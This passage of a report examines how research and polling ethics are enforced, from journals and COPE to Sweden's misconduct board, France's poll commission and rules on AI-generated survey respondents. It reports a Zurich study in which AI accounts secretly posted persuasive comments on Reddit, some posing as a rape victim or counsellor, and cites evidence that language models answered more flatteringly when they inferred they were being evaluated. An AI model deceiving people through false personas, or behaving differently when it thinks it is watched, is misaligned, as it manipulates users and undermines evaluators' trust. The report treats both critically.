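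A more serious objection is that the table mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Writing a sentence about data takes a minute, while preparing the data may take a week, so more people would write the sentence whatever penalty the journal threatened. The cancer study avoids this problem by comparing the same task under different policies. The odds that authors shared their data were 9.5 times as high in journals that required sharing as in journals with no policy. If one author in ten shared without a policy, about half would share under a mandatory one. Journals that only encouraged sharing did no better than those with no policy.

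Even so, only 29 papers fell under the mandatory policies, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31. Authors also choose their journals, and researchers in fields where everyone deposits data will not mind a journal that requires it. Selection also affects the COVID-19 trials, since a well-run trial is more likely both to register on time and to get into a good journal.

Funders and the law also pushed researchers to register trials. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials, and some ethics boards and trials units enforce it too. Blanco and colleagues found that the odds of not being registered in advance were one-fifth as high for trials with non-profit funding as for trials that declared no funding. Funders may have insisted on registration, or their money may have paid for staff who knew the rules.

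None of this can explain the 2005 surge in registration, which came two years before that law and within months of the editors' deadline. A 1997 American law had already required registration of some trials without producing a similar surge. It is reasonable to credit the journals with getting scientists to register, and to give them part of the credit for the slower improvement since then.

### What COPE can do to a journal

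If refusals work only when editors check, someone has to make them check. The obvious candidate is the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity that advises journals on misconduct. According to COPE's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), it had 14,813 members in September 2025, and nearly all major publishers have agreed to enrol their journals.

Anyone may raise a concern about a member journal. COPE then reviews the steps the journal took, but doesn't investigate the facts, overrule an editor's decision or consider a case that is before the courts. It also asks people not to discuss their case on social media during the review. COPE (2023) reports that it handled at least 93 concerns in 2023, most often about how journals dealt with retractions. That is about one for every 150 members, but like AAPOR's count of complaints, it is a poor measure of the number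 of breaches.

For a journal that persistently refuses to cooperate, COPE (2019) sets out a sequence of penalties:

1. a private letter to the journal and its publisher
2. probation for a set period
3. removal from membership, after which the journal may eventually reapply

COPE treats removing a journal as a last resort because it would then lose its influence over that journal. This is a fair reason, but it gives the worst-behaved members the most bargaining power.

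COPE is cautious even though it has the protections that the British Polling Council lacks. It is a company limited by guarantee, it insures its trustees, and it spent £682,134 in 2024, about 170 times the polling council's income. Yet it rates its risk of litigation as low to medium because, it says, it does not offer judgements. Money and insurance may be necessary before an association will punish its members, but they are not enough.

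The committee has changed its mind about how firm to sound. In 2017 COPE dropped the title "Code of Conduct," explaining that people had misread it as quasi-legal. In July 2026 it brought the title back, with mandatory standards, after members complained that the replacement was too vague. Its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, still says that "COPE is not a regulator" in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026). COPE had expected to launch its new complaints process by the end of 2025, but it had not done so when she spoke in August 2026.

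In University Affairs' *A failure to COPE*, a Canadian academic who had complained to COPE without success accused it of allowing "ethics laundering", in which a journal can advertise its membership however it behaves. One unhappy complainant's account is weak evidence, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme faced the same danger.

### Paper mills and mass retractions

Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or worthless papers. They pose a different problem for a system that relies on refusing papers, because they can gain control over which papers are refused. Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021, had about 250 journals and published many special issues run by outside guest editors. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (2023) gives Wiley's account of how fraudulent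 guest editors got past its procedures. Retraction Watch reported that a professor had used a former student's identity and email account to edit special issues of two journals.

Hindawi's first retraction announcement, in September 2022, covered just over 500 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). The publisher had found the same people manipulating reviews in one journal after another, and had brought in data analysts and lawyers. By December 2023 it had retracted more than 8,000 papers in a single year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), so The Scientist's figure of almost 8,000 for all publishers that year was too low. Wiley put its lost revenue at $35–40 million and dropped the Hindawi name. The total passed 11,300 by May 2024, when, as UKSG (2024)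 relays, Wiley closed 19 more of the journals, attributing the closures to other factors such as low submissions.

Wiley cleaned up thoroughly, but late. The journals had accepted the retracted papers in an average of 46 days, and the papers then stayed in the record for an average of 526 days. The retractions don't give a compliance rate, because they include only the papers one publisher caught, and the share of all papers that came from paper mills is unknown. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), from the publishers' trade association, counts 4.4 million papers in 2020 and 6.3 million in 2025. If all of Hindawi's retracted papers had appeared in one year among 5 million others, they would have made up about 0.2% of the total.

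COPE's role in this was advisory. It held a summit with STM in 2023 that led to United2Act, a joint initiative against paper mills. In 2025 it issued new retraction guidelines, under which journals should retract a paper if they can't verify who wrote it (Library Learning Space, 2025). By then, Hindawi had been retracting such papers for almost three years.

The real pressure on journals has lately come from Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, an index that many universities use to decide which publications count. A journal that Clarivate drops loses its impact factor, the citation score that attracts authors. Clarivate dropped *Science of the Total Environment*, an Elsevier journal, in November 2025. The journal then retracted 165 papers in 2026, most of them over suspicious changes of authorship or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal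 retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). Clarivate had dropped *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, in May 2025, and that journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

The order of events doesn't prove that delisting caused the retractions, since a publisher may already have been investigating when the index acted. Hindawi's first retractions came before Clarivate delisted any of its journals. But a publisher that wants a journal back in the index has an obvious reason to clean it up. Ross (2026), in *Who is to blame for a journal's recent glut of retractions?*, asks whether editors who handle hundreds of papers a year can be expected to spot a late change of authors, or whether publishers should build systems to do it. Delisting at least penalizes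 the publisher, who can afford such systems, but it also hurts honest authors, whose next paper in the journal may no longer count towards a job or a grant.

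## Where law or money stands behind the rules

Clarivate can hurt a journal only because universities choose to rely on its index. Governments can do more, because they fund much research and can fine or imprison people. In several fields they have backed up a profession's own rules or replaced them, usually after a scandal.

### Experiments on people

Doctors had written rules about experiments long before any government enforced them. The American Medical Association called for the subject's voluntary consent in 1946. The following year, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg listed ten conditions for an acceptable experiment, starting with consent. The World Medical Association adopted its principles, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. But nobody had the job of checking whether researchers followed these rules.

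Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 ethically doubtful studies in *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966). In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. In another, doctors deliberately infected children at an institution for the mentally disabled with hepatitis. Beecher also went through 100 consecutive studies on people that a leading journal had published in 1964, and thought 12 of them unethical. This was one man's judgement, but it suggests that about one study in eight broke rules that the profession claimed to accept.

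Beecher named none of the researchers, and relied on conscientious investigators and on editors who would refuse to publish improperly obtained results. New York's licensing authorities put Chester Southam, who led the cancer-cell study, on probation for a year, but a few years later his colleagues elected him president of the American Association for Cancer Research.

The Tuskegee study was worse, and its doctors reported it openly in about a dozen papers. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 black men with syphilis in Alabama to see what the disease did if untreated. Its doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and kept penicillin from them even after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, began objecting in 1966. A government panel reviewed the study in 1969 and decided to continue it, and local medical societies supported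 the decision. The study ended only after Buxtun went to the press and the Associated Press ran the story in July 1972.

Anyone who read the journals could have detected this breach, but the people with the power to stop the study saw nothing wrong with it. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions applying for federal health grants to have an ethics board review their research on people. The health service had asked its grantees for something similar since 1966, but the Act put the requirement into law.

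The law moved review to the start of a study, when a board can still prevent harm, and added a penalty that universities fear. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. Federal officials then suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days, a penalty no medical association could have imposed.

The law did less to make review boards independent. A board needs at least five members, but only one has to come from outside the institution, and commercial boards are funded by fees from the companies whose studies they review. The law also covers only some research, mainly federally funded studies and tests of products that need government approval. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread from person to person. Researchers at Cornell University helped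 design the study and write it up, but Cornell's board decided it did not have to review the project because Facebook had collected the data.

### Gene splicing

Molecular biologists made rules before anything had gone wrong. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would splice DNA from cancer-causing viruses into them. By Berg's later account, everyone complied, although nobody could have forced them to.

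The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The group also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

This is the most successful self-regulation described here, but the conditions were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the work, so a breach would have been hard to hide. The pause was short, and everyone expected to resume their research once there were rules. Scientists also had reason to think Congress would write the rules if they didn't, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill.

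In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so it had a reason to watch all its laboratories, including those with private funding.

In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by adding genes to their bone marrow cells. He had asked the university's ethics board to approve such an attempt but did not wait for its approval. The NIH found that he had broken both its rules on human subjects and its gene-splicing guidelines. Cline lost some of his grants, and for three years he had to attach the NIH's findings to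 every new application and get special approval for any work on people or with spliced DNA. He resigned as head of his division but kept his post at the university.

The penalty was moderate, but it affected Cline even though he had treated his patients in two other countries, because his funding came from the United States. It would not have affected a company that took no NIH money. Genentech, the first big gene-splicing company, opened in 1976, the year the guidelines were issued. Bills to extend the guidelines to everyone failed in Congress in the late 1970s, partly because scientists lobbied against the bills, and the NIH could only invite companies to comply voluntarily. Some local governments passed binding rules of their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory in 1977.

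No one has traced an epidemic to a gene-splicing laboratory, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines as researchers gained experience. That makes it hard to know how much exempting private companies mattered. The rules may have prevented accidents, or the experiments may have been safer than Berg's group feared.

### Misconduct in American research

The United States also uses grants to police fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees research funded by the federal health agencies, and the National Science Foundation's inspector general does the same for that agency's grants. ORI rarely investigates cases itself. The accused researcher's university investigates and sends ORI a report to review.

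According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it received 446 allegations in 2025. It also closed 127 cases that universities had fully investigated:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| University found no misconduct, and ORI agreed | 43 |
| University found misconduct, but ORI declined to pursue it | 82 |
| ORI made its own finding of misconduct | 2 |

Universities had therefore found misconduct in at least 82 of the 127 cases, or 65%, while ORI made a finding in fewer than 2%. When ORI declines to pursue a case, it means that ORI thought a separate federal finding unwarranted or the university's own penalty sufficient, not that it cleared the researcher. ORI publishes its findings with the researcher's name, but universities often keep theirs private, so the next employer of one of those 82 researchers may never hear about the case.

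The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) reports that two findings is ORI's fewest since at least 2006, compared with an average of about ten a year. The office had lost staff and changed leaders. Better behaviour is unlikely to explain the drop, since ORI closed more cases than the year before and universities were still finding plenty of misconduct. A publicly funded enforcer can become weaker when a government cuts its budget.

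Criminal penalties can be much harsher than ORI's periods of supervision and temporary funding bans. Dong-Pyou Han of Iowa State University added human antibodies to rabbit blood to make an HIV vaccine look effective. In 2013, ORI barred him from federal funding for three years. After a senator complained that this was too light, prosecutors charged Han with making false statements to obtain grants, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay $7.2 million. Such prosecutions are very rare, and they depend on the researcher having lied to the government.

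Federal money has given the system a wide reach. More than 6,000 institutions keep a formal assurance on file that they have procedures for handling allegations, and problems with the assurance can hold up their grants. But the accused's employer still judges each case first, and a finding against the accused will embarrass the employer and may require it to return money.

### Sweden's national board

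Sweden had the same arrangement until one surgeon's case discredited it. Paolo Macchiarini, of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, became famous for replacing patients' windpipes with plastic tubes seeded with their own stem cells. Most of those patients died. In 2014 four doctors at the university hospital reported that Macchiarini's papers made the results look much better than they were. An outside expert appointed by the institute agreed in May 2015. The institute's head, Anders Hamsten, cleared Macchiarini anyway that August.

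In January 2016 Swedish television broadcast a documentary about the operations. Hamsten resigned within weeks, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini and reopened the case. The institute found him guilty of misconduct in 2018, and in 2023 an appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for assaulting three patients. As at Tuskegee, insiders had complained through the proper channels, but a journalist's reporting led to action.

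In January 2020 Sweden moved research misconduct cases from universities to a national board, Npof. According to Npof's *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025), the government made the change because universities had no common definition of misconduct and handled similar cases differently, and because people doubted that universities could be impartial while protecting their own reputations. The government appoints the board's members, who are senior researchers, and its chair must be a current or former judge. Universities must refer any case where they have grounds to suspect misconduct, and the threshold for suspicion is deliberately low.

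The board's decisions in its first five years were:

| Year | Misconduct | Cleared | Outside the board's remit | Misconduct as a share of cases it judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 29% |
| 2021 | 2 | 23 | 7 | 8% |
| 2022 | 7 | 23 | 10 | 23% |
| 2023 | 9 | 23 | 14 | 28% |
| 2024 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 41% |
| **Total** | **33** | **95** | **57** | **26%** |

The rising share after 2021 may mean the board has become stricter or people now send it better cases, but the numbers are too small to tell. In five of the 16 clearances in 2024, the board did find serious fabrication, falsification or plagiarism but could not show that anyone had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

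Sweden has only about 10 million people, but its board found misconduct in 11 cases in one year, about as many as the American office, ORI, averaged at the time. The comparison is rough because ORI covers only federally funded health research, but Swedish researchers clearly run a real risk of being judged by an independent body. The courts have mostly supported the board. By the end of 2024 they had decided 12 appeals on their merits and agreed with the board in eight. Only the accused can appeal, and courts have turned away every complainant who tried.

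In Sweden, Npof now decides whether a researcher is guilty of misconduct, but the employer still decides the penalty. Universities must tell journals and funders about a guilty verdict, which may lead to a retraction. Npof reports that the usual response is training or information, and that disciplinary measures are uncommon and mostly spoken reprimands. A university can therefore still be lenient with a star researcher it wants to keep.

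The board also struggles to find experts. In a small country the few people who understand a field often know the accused, and the work is laborious and wins them little credit. Thomas Bull, who chaired the board until 2025, wrote that the shortage of experts had lengthened cases, most of which end with the researcher cleared. Detection has not changed much, since the board mostly waits for reports of misconduct. Of its 32 new cases in 2024, 19 came from individuals and 13 from universities.

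### France checks every election poll

France has regulated election polls by law since 1977. The officials who now enforce the law say that before then, organizations with no scientific method posed as polling institutes and gave figures to the press.

*Loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* (Commission des sondages, 1977) covers any poll published in France that has a direct or indirect link to an election debate. The pollster must file a notice with the commission before publication. The notice names the client, and the buyer if different, and describes the sample, the incentives, the share of people who did not answer and the criteria for weighting. Breaking the law carries a fine of up to €75,000, and so does using the word *sondage* ("poll") for an election survey that doesn't meet the legal definition.

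French law binds whoever commissions, conducts or publishes a poll. When JL Partners concealed a client in 2026, the British Polling Council could act only against the firm, which was its member. The French commission is also more independent than any professional body in this report. Six of its nine members come from the three highest courts, and the president and the heads of the two chambers of parliament each choose one of the other three. Members cannot have taken money from a pollster or a media company in the three years before they join, or take any for three years after they leave.

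AAPOR and the commission differ most in how they detect violations. AAPOR waits for complaints or reads two reports per member every two years, whereas the commission's experts examine every election poll, usually within 24 to 48 hours. They check how the pollster got from the raw answers to the published figures and whether it applied the same weighting criteria to every candidate. The commission's president, Jean Gaeremynck, and its secretary-general, Stéphane Hoynck, described this work under oath to a parliamentary inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 22* (2025), a transcript from the lower house of parliament, gives 618 polls for 2017 and 514 for 2022.

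This costs very little. In the House of Lords' *Oral and Written Evidence*, the commission reported that it had one permanent secretary and paid three outside experts €135 per file. If one expert had read each of the 618 polls in 2017, the fees would have come to about €83,000.

The commission's strongest power is to order a correction, which the newspaper or broadcaster has to publish as prominently as the poll itself. It made the *Huffington Post* publish one over a YouGov poll published on 8 February 2024. The commission's experts could not follow YouGov's method, even after two hearings and a visit from staff at the firm's English headquarters. One expert then took all the files but could not reproduce the results. YouGov's figures were close to those of other pollsters, so comparing published results would not have revealed the problem.

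### What the French law leaves out

The YouGov correction appeared on 2 April, almost eight weeks after the poll. Gaeremynck said blocking a poll in advance would raise constitutional questions about press freedom, so the commission can act only after publication. France once banned the publication of new polls in the week before a vote, but its highest court for civil and criminal cases ruled in 2001 that this violated freedom of expression. The ban now covers only voting day and the day before.

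Foreign firms are hard for the commission to police. In April 2022 the Brazilian pollster AtlasIntel published a poll in which Marine Le Pen narrowly won the second round of the presidential election. AtlasIntel did not answer the commission's questions, and the commission could only issue a public warning. Hoynck said the commission would seriously consider going to the public prosecutor if this happened again. When a deputy asked how often the commission had used its criminal powers, neither official gave a number.

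Corrections are rare. The commission issued seven during the 2012 presidential election and none in 2017, when pollsters published 560 polls on the presidential race. It issued six between 2018 and June 2021, according to a later Commission des sondages report. Gaeremynck says firms take great care to avoid corrections because polls advertise their work and some media companies have cancelled contracts after a correction. That is plausible, since the commission checks every poll, but a lenient commission would also issue few corrections.

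Antoine Léaument, the left-wing deputy who led the inquiry, prefers the second explanation. In the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections* (2025), he accuses the commission of too often siding with pollsters. Léaument has a political interest here, because several firms' final polls in 2022 understated the vote of his party's candidate, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, by four or five points. But according to the Assemblée nationale, a witness who was not defending a candidate's score also complained to the inquiry that people still flout the duty to publish details such as margins of error.

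Some of Léaument's criticisms are hard to dismiss. The public notice lists the weighting criteria but need not explain how the pollster applied them, because some firms treat this as a trade secret. Outsiders therefore have to trust the commission. The bill *Proposition de loi visant à renforcer l'encadrement de l'usage* (Léaument, Panot and colleagues, 2026) would make the commission publish the anonymised raw data and the weighting formulas within days. It would also cover political polls unrelated to an election, which nobody checks at present. Léaument and colleagues cite surveys that appeared to show that two-thirds of the French believed in the "great replacement", a racist conspiracy theory. Private polls would still go unchecked, as they do in South Korea.

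The bill goes too far in other places. It would ban any reward for taking part in a political poll, though Hoynck says the usual reward is less than a euro in loyalty points and thinks it helps pollsters reach people who would otherwise refuse. It would also ban polls on voting intentions until candidates have registered. The courts might well strike down that ban, as they did the week-long one.

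### Why Britain kept self-regulation

A House of Lords committee considered the French system in 2017 and 2018, after British polls were wrong about two general elections and the Brexit referendum. Eight polling firms told the committee in a joint submission that state regulation would stifle innovation and deny voters basic information, while hedge funds paid for private polls and profited from them. The government said it had no plans to intervene and regarded polling methods as a matter for academics.

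The hedge-fund argument is a good one against banning polls before an election, since the rich would go on commissioning them, but not against checking the polls that newspapers print, which is most of what the French commission does. The argument that regulation discourages innovation is stronger. The commission told the committee that pollsters had "become accustomed" to asking what they were allowed to do, and that none had a request pending to try anything new. According to WAPOR's *Comments on the UK House of Lords Report on Political Polling*, after polls underestimated Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002, the commission made firms declare their adjustments at the start of the campaign and barred them from changing method partway through. This prevents pollsters from nudging their figures towards everyone else's, but also from fixing a mistake.

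The committee chose to strengthen self-regulation. It rejected a ban on pre-election polls "for now" but warned that the case for one would grow if the industry did not "get its house in order". The House of Lords' *Lords to debate polling and digital media report* lists the committee's proposals, including a larger role for the British Polling Council, training for journalists, and Electoral Commission reports on polling. In December 2020 a follow-up committee welcomed the industry's progress.

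The committee gave the council no money for its larger role. The French commission's reading fees in a busy election year come to about twenty times the council's present income. With proper funding, Britain could have adopted the checks without the ban.

### An ethics committee that could only advise

Public universities can also run experiments that the rules don't cover. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the argument could exploit them. According to the researchers' draft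 paper, the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human-written ones did.

The participants had not consented, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The faculty's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without following this advice, which they were entitled to do because it was not binding. Swiss law requires approval for research on diseases and the human body, which does not include studies of online persuasion. The forum's moderators also say that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

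The moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over, when the researchers told them. They complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers, whom the university never named, then decided not to publish.

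The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Making its approval compulsory would be a better remedy, and would have stopped this experiment at the planning stage. Compulsory approval would not stop a company or a campaign from running the same experiment, since neither has an ethics committee.

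## Governing AI-generated survey data

A survey with no human participants would not normally go to an ethics board, even an advisory one like Zurich's, so professional codes are the main check on companies that sell synthetic respondents. The codes also have to cover bogus respondents, who may be in a pollster's sample without the pollster knowing.

### What AAPOR's 2026 code requires

AAPOR's members had two weeks to comment on the draft of the June 2026 code, according to AAPOR's *Call for Comments* (2026). The approved version defines participants and respondents as human beings and does not count answers that an AI system generates, infers or models. Because "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come mainly from people, researchers should not use those words for AI-generated data.

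AAPOR regulates what data from synthetic respondents can be called, reasonably assuming that readers take "poll" to mean that people answered questions. It does not ban synthetic respondents or set an accuracy standard for them.

Samples that mix human and simulated responses are harder to govern. A pollster who interviews 400 people and adds 600 simulated ones might report a sample of 1,000 and a margin of error of 3.1 points, when the 400 interviews alone would give 4.9. AAPOR requires the pollster to disclose that the sample was not all human and to give the number of human responses, so a careful reader could work out the larger margin. It is less clear whether the pollster may call the result a poll. AAPOR's code reserves the word for data whose "primary source" is people, which rules out a sample that is 60% simulated. But in its summary for members, AAPOR says the restriction applies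 to AI-generated data "alone", which would allow it.

Researchers who use AI-generated answers must also describe how they produced them. If researchers used AI to collect or process data, such as by interviewing people, cleaning data or sorting answers into categories, they must name the task and explain when people checked the output. The rules also address bogus respondents by requiring pollsters to disclose if they took no steps to ensure data quality.

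The code lets a researcher report that information about the task or the human checks is "unknown or not available". This is reasonable because pollsters often buy interviews from a panel company that won't explain its methods, and requiring them to report facts they don't have would encourage them to guess.

But the option to write "unknown" also rewards pollsters for not asking whether AI wrote any of the responses. Suppose two pollsters buy the same sample. One presses the supplier, learns that AI wrote some of the responses and has to publish that, while the other asks nothing, writes "unknown" and still complies. AAPOR could fix this by requiring pollsters to state whether they asked and what the supplier replied. It already has a similar rule for sampling, under which researchers must name the supplier and note any details it failed to provide.

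### What other associations ask for

The Insights Association's guidance focuses more on the people whose data go into the model. When a firm builds synthetic respondents from old interviews, the interviewees may not expect to be simulated, because they agreed to answer a survey. Courtright advises firms to mention such uses when they ask for consent, and to consider leaving out data if the consent didn't cover those uses. AAPOR has no specific rule about this.

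The Insights Association is less strict about labels than AAPOR. Courtright writes of "synthetic participants", a contradiction in terms under AAPOR's definition, and asks firms to disclose them to research buyers and stakeholders. Stakeholders arguably include newspaper readers, but a firm could easily read the term more narrowly. The guidance goes further than AAPOR on quality, because it tells firms not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without "appropriate validation", though it doesn't define what validation is appropriate.

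The other bodies can rely on general duties. The ICC/ESOMAR code requires honesty and transparency whatever the method, and ESOMAR has published questions for buyers to ask suppliers of AI-based research. The MRS has published reports on generative AI that cover synthetic respondents, but they are not binding. The British Polling Council makes members publish how they obtained their interviews, so a member that conducted no interviews could hardly comply without disclosing that. The council has no remit over methods, so it would have little ground to object once the member had disclosed this.

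General professional duties are enough to prohibit a firm from passing off simulated answers as real ones, but they help much less when a firm calls the result a poll and mentions the simulation in a note at the end.

### How closely simulated answers match real ones

To make a synthetic respondent, a company typically gives a language model a profile, such as a white man in his thirties without a degree who lives in Virginia, and asks how that person would answer. *Simulating Public Opinion* explains that the profiles come from outside sources such as real surveys. The answers from thousands of profiles produce a table that looks like a poll's.

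Tests of AI-generated survey data have been discouraging so far. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, describes two. In 2024 Joshua Clinton, Jennifer Larson and colleagues found that ChatGPT could sometimes reproduce broad averages, but that its answers varied too little and the relationships between them often differed from those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. In February 2026, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* compared daily AI answers with high-quality polls from the 2024 campaign and found that every model overstated Kamala Harris's favourability, often by a large margin.

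AI-generated survey data can match the correct national figure while understating the variation within groups. Suppose a country is half rural and half urban, and 70% of rural people and 30% of urban people support a policy. A model that nearly always gives the most likely answer for each profile might report 95% and 5%. The national figure would still be correct at 50%, but the gap between the two groups would have grown from 40 points to 90. A client who checked only the national figure would think the simulation had worked. This fits Courtney Kennedy's account of the research, in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, that AI systems stereotype groups, struggle to reflect Republican views and understate disagreement.

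Better models may not solve this by themselves. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites evidence that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave more flattering answers when they inferred that someone was evaluating them, and that the bias was larger in the more recent models. Those models are now well out of date, but the result suggests that more capable models do not necessarily imitate ordinary people better.

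Meneses's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* describes a more successful experiment that started with real people. Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch had language models read posts on X from the 2020 US presidential campaign and infer each user's characteristics and vote. They then adjusted the results with MRP, the method behind YouGov's constituency poll. Their state forecasts were comparable to those of leading poll aggregators. They warned that a model might already have absorbed information about the outcome, a problem for any test that uses a past election.

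Most polls depend on a model too, as defenders of simulation could point out. A pollster who weights an opt-in sample or uses MRP is estimating what people who never answered would have said. But those estimates start from people who answered the question. If a scandal changes voters' minds on Tuesday, interviews on Wednesday will pick it up, whereas a simulation can only reflect the change if someone gives it new evidence, which will often be a poll. 50+1 expects simulations to become very accurate, perhaps soon, but still wouldn't call them polls.

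### A poll that asked nobody

In March 2026 the American think tank Heartland Forward published a poll on deaths in pregnancy and childbirth for which a company called Aaru had simulated every respondent. The *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that nearly 60% of the simulated respondents said they or someone close to them had experienced complications.

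Heartland Forward disclosed in a note at the end that Aaru simulated thousands of individuals, and it described the method on its website as "simulation-based polling". According to 50+1, Axios nevertheless reported the results like those of any other poll.

The release predates AAPOR's new code, so it broke none of these rules, but it shows what the rules would change:

| AAPOR's June 2026 rule | What Heartland Forward published |
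|---|---|
| Use "poll" and "survey" only for data from people | "Maternal Health Poll" |
| Only human beings are respondents | Figures for "Black respondents" and "rural respondents" |
| Describe how AI generated the answers | A sentence about simulating people from demographic and behavioural data |
| Describe how people checked the output | A claim that Aaru's data are "exceptionally accurate", with no test cited |
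| Acknowledge the limitations, including those of AI tools | A claim that the method, unlike polling, is not subject to bias |

The least reliable figures were probably the comparisons between groups. Heartland Forward reported that 51.1% of black respondents were extremely concerned, compared with 28.8% of white respondents, and that concern was much lower in Tennessee, Kentucky and Arkansas than in the Northeast. These gaps may be real, but a model that exaggerates differences between groups would also produce them, and readers can't tell from the release which is the case. The finding that only 43.6% of people knew that the US has a higher death rate than similar countries is just as odd, because it is a software estimate of how many people knew.

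A disclosure rule alone would not have helped much here, because the sponsor revealed the most important fact and a national news outlet still treated the numbers as a poll. This is the best argument for AAPOR's decision to regulate terminology as well as disclosure.

The same project commissioned another national poll. In July, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that nearly eight in ten voters were more likely to support a candidate who championed maternal health reform. By then AAPOR had reserved the word "poll" for interviews with people, but readers can rely on that definition only if sponsors and journalists also adopt it, which AAPOR can't require.

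### What an aggregator can refuse

50+1 responded to the Aaru release, and to another simulated "poll" that the Public Sentiment Institute published the same month, by excluding all such results from its averages. Its policy is stricter than AAPOR's code because it also excludes mixed samples, even if the pollster discloses them.

The statistical reason for the policy is that averaging polls reduces error only when their errors differ. Five random polls of 1,000 people typically have sampling errors of about 1.6 points each, and their average has a typical error of about 0.7. If five simulations rely on the same model, and that model leans three points towards one party, their average will lean three points too. Simulating 50,000 people instead of 500 doesn't help, because it adds no information about the public. And if simulations learn from polls while poll averages include simulations,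 the two will come to agree whether or not they are accurate.

An aggregator's refusal to include a poll hurts election pollsters, who want to appear in the averages, but it did not hurt Heartland Forward, a think tank that wanted publicity for a health campaign. Aggregators also rely on sellers to be honest about using AI, which will matter more as samples that mix human and synthetic respondents become routine. In March 2026 the survey software company Qualtrics announced that its clients could combine human and synthetic panels on one platform.

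### How a few bogus respondents distort a poll

When nobody declares the fake answers, even a few can ruin an estimate. Suppose that 2% of adults truly do something, and that 5% of a poll's sample are bots that answer yes to everything. The other 95% of the sample are real people who answer honestly, so the poll will show

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%.

The poll more than triples the true figure. The damage depends heavily on how common the behaviour is:

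| True share | Share in a poll with 5% yes-saying bots |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% |
| 8% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% |

With this contamination, an election poll in a close race could be off by 2.5 points and still be useful, while a poll about a rare habit would be worthless. A larger sample doesn't help if the share of bots stays the same. Weighting doesn't help either, because bots will report whatever age and sex the pollster needs.

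The assumption that bots always answer yes is extreme, but Kennedy says bogus respondents do disproportionately choose positive answers. Meneses reports a finding by Shalom Jaffe and colleagues that people who fake their way into surveys say yes to almost anything to stay eligible for more surveys. If the bots in the example answered at random, the poll would show 4.4%, still more than double the true figure.

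Pollsters can also estimate how much of a sample is fake by asking a question whose true answer they know. If the true share is 2% and the survey finds 6.9%, about 5% of the sample is probably fake. The Pew Research Center did something similar in 2022, when it asked people in an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes.

### The missing churchgoers

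In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on a YouGov survey. It claimed that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among young people. The society withdrew the report shortly before Easter 2026 because YouGov had found fraudulent respondents in the sample.

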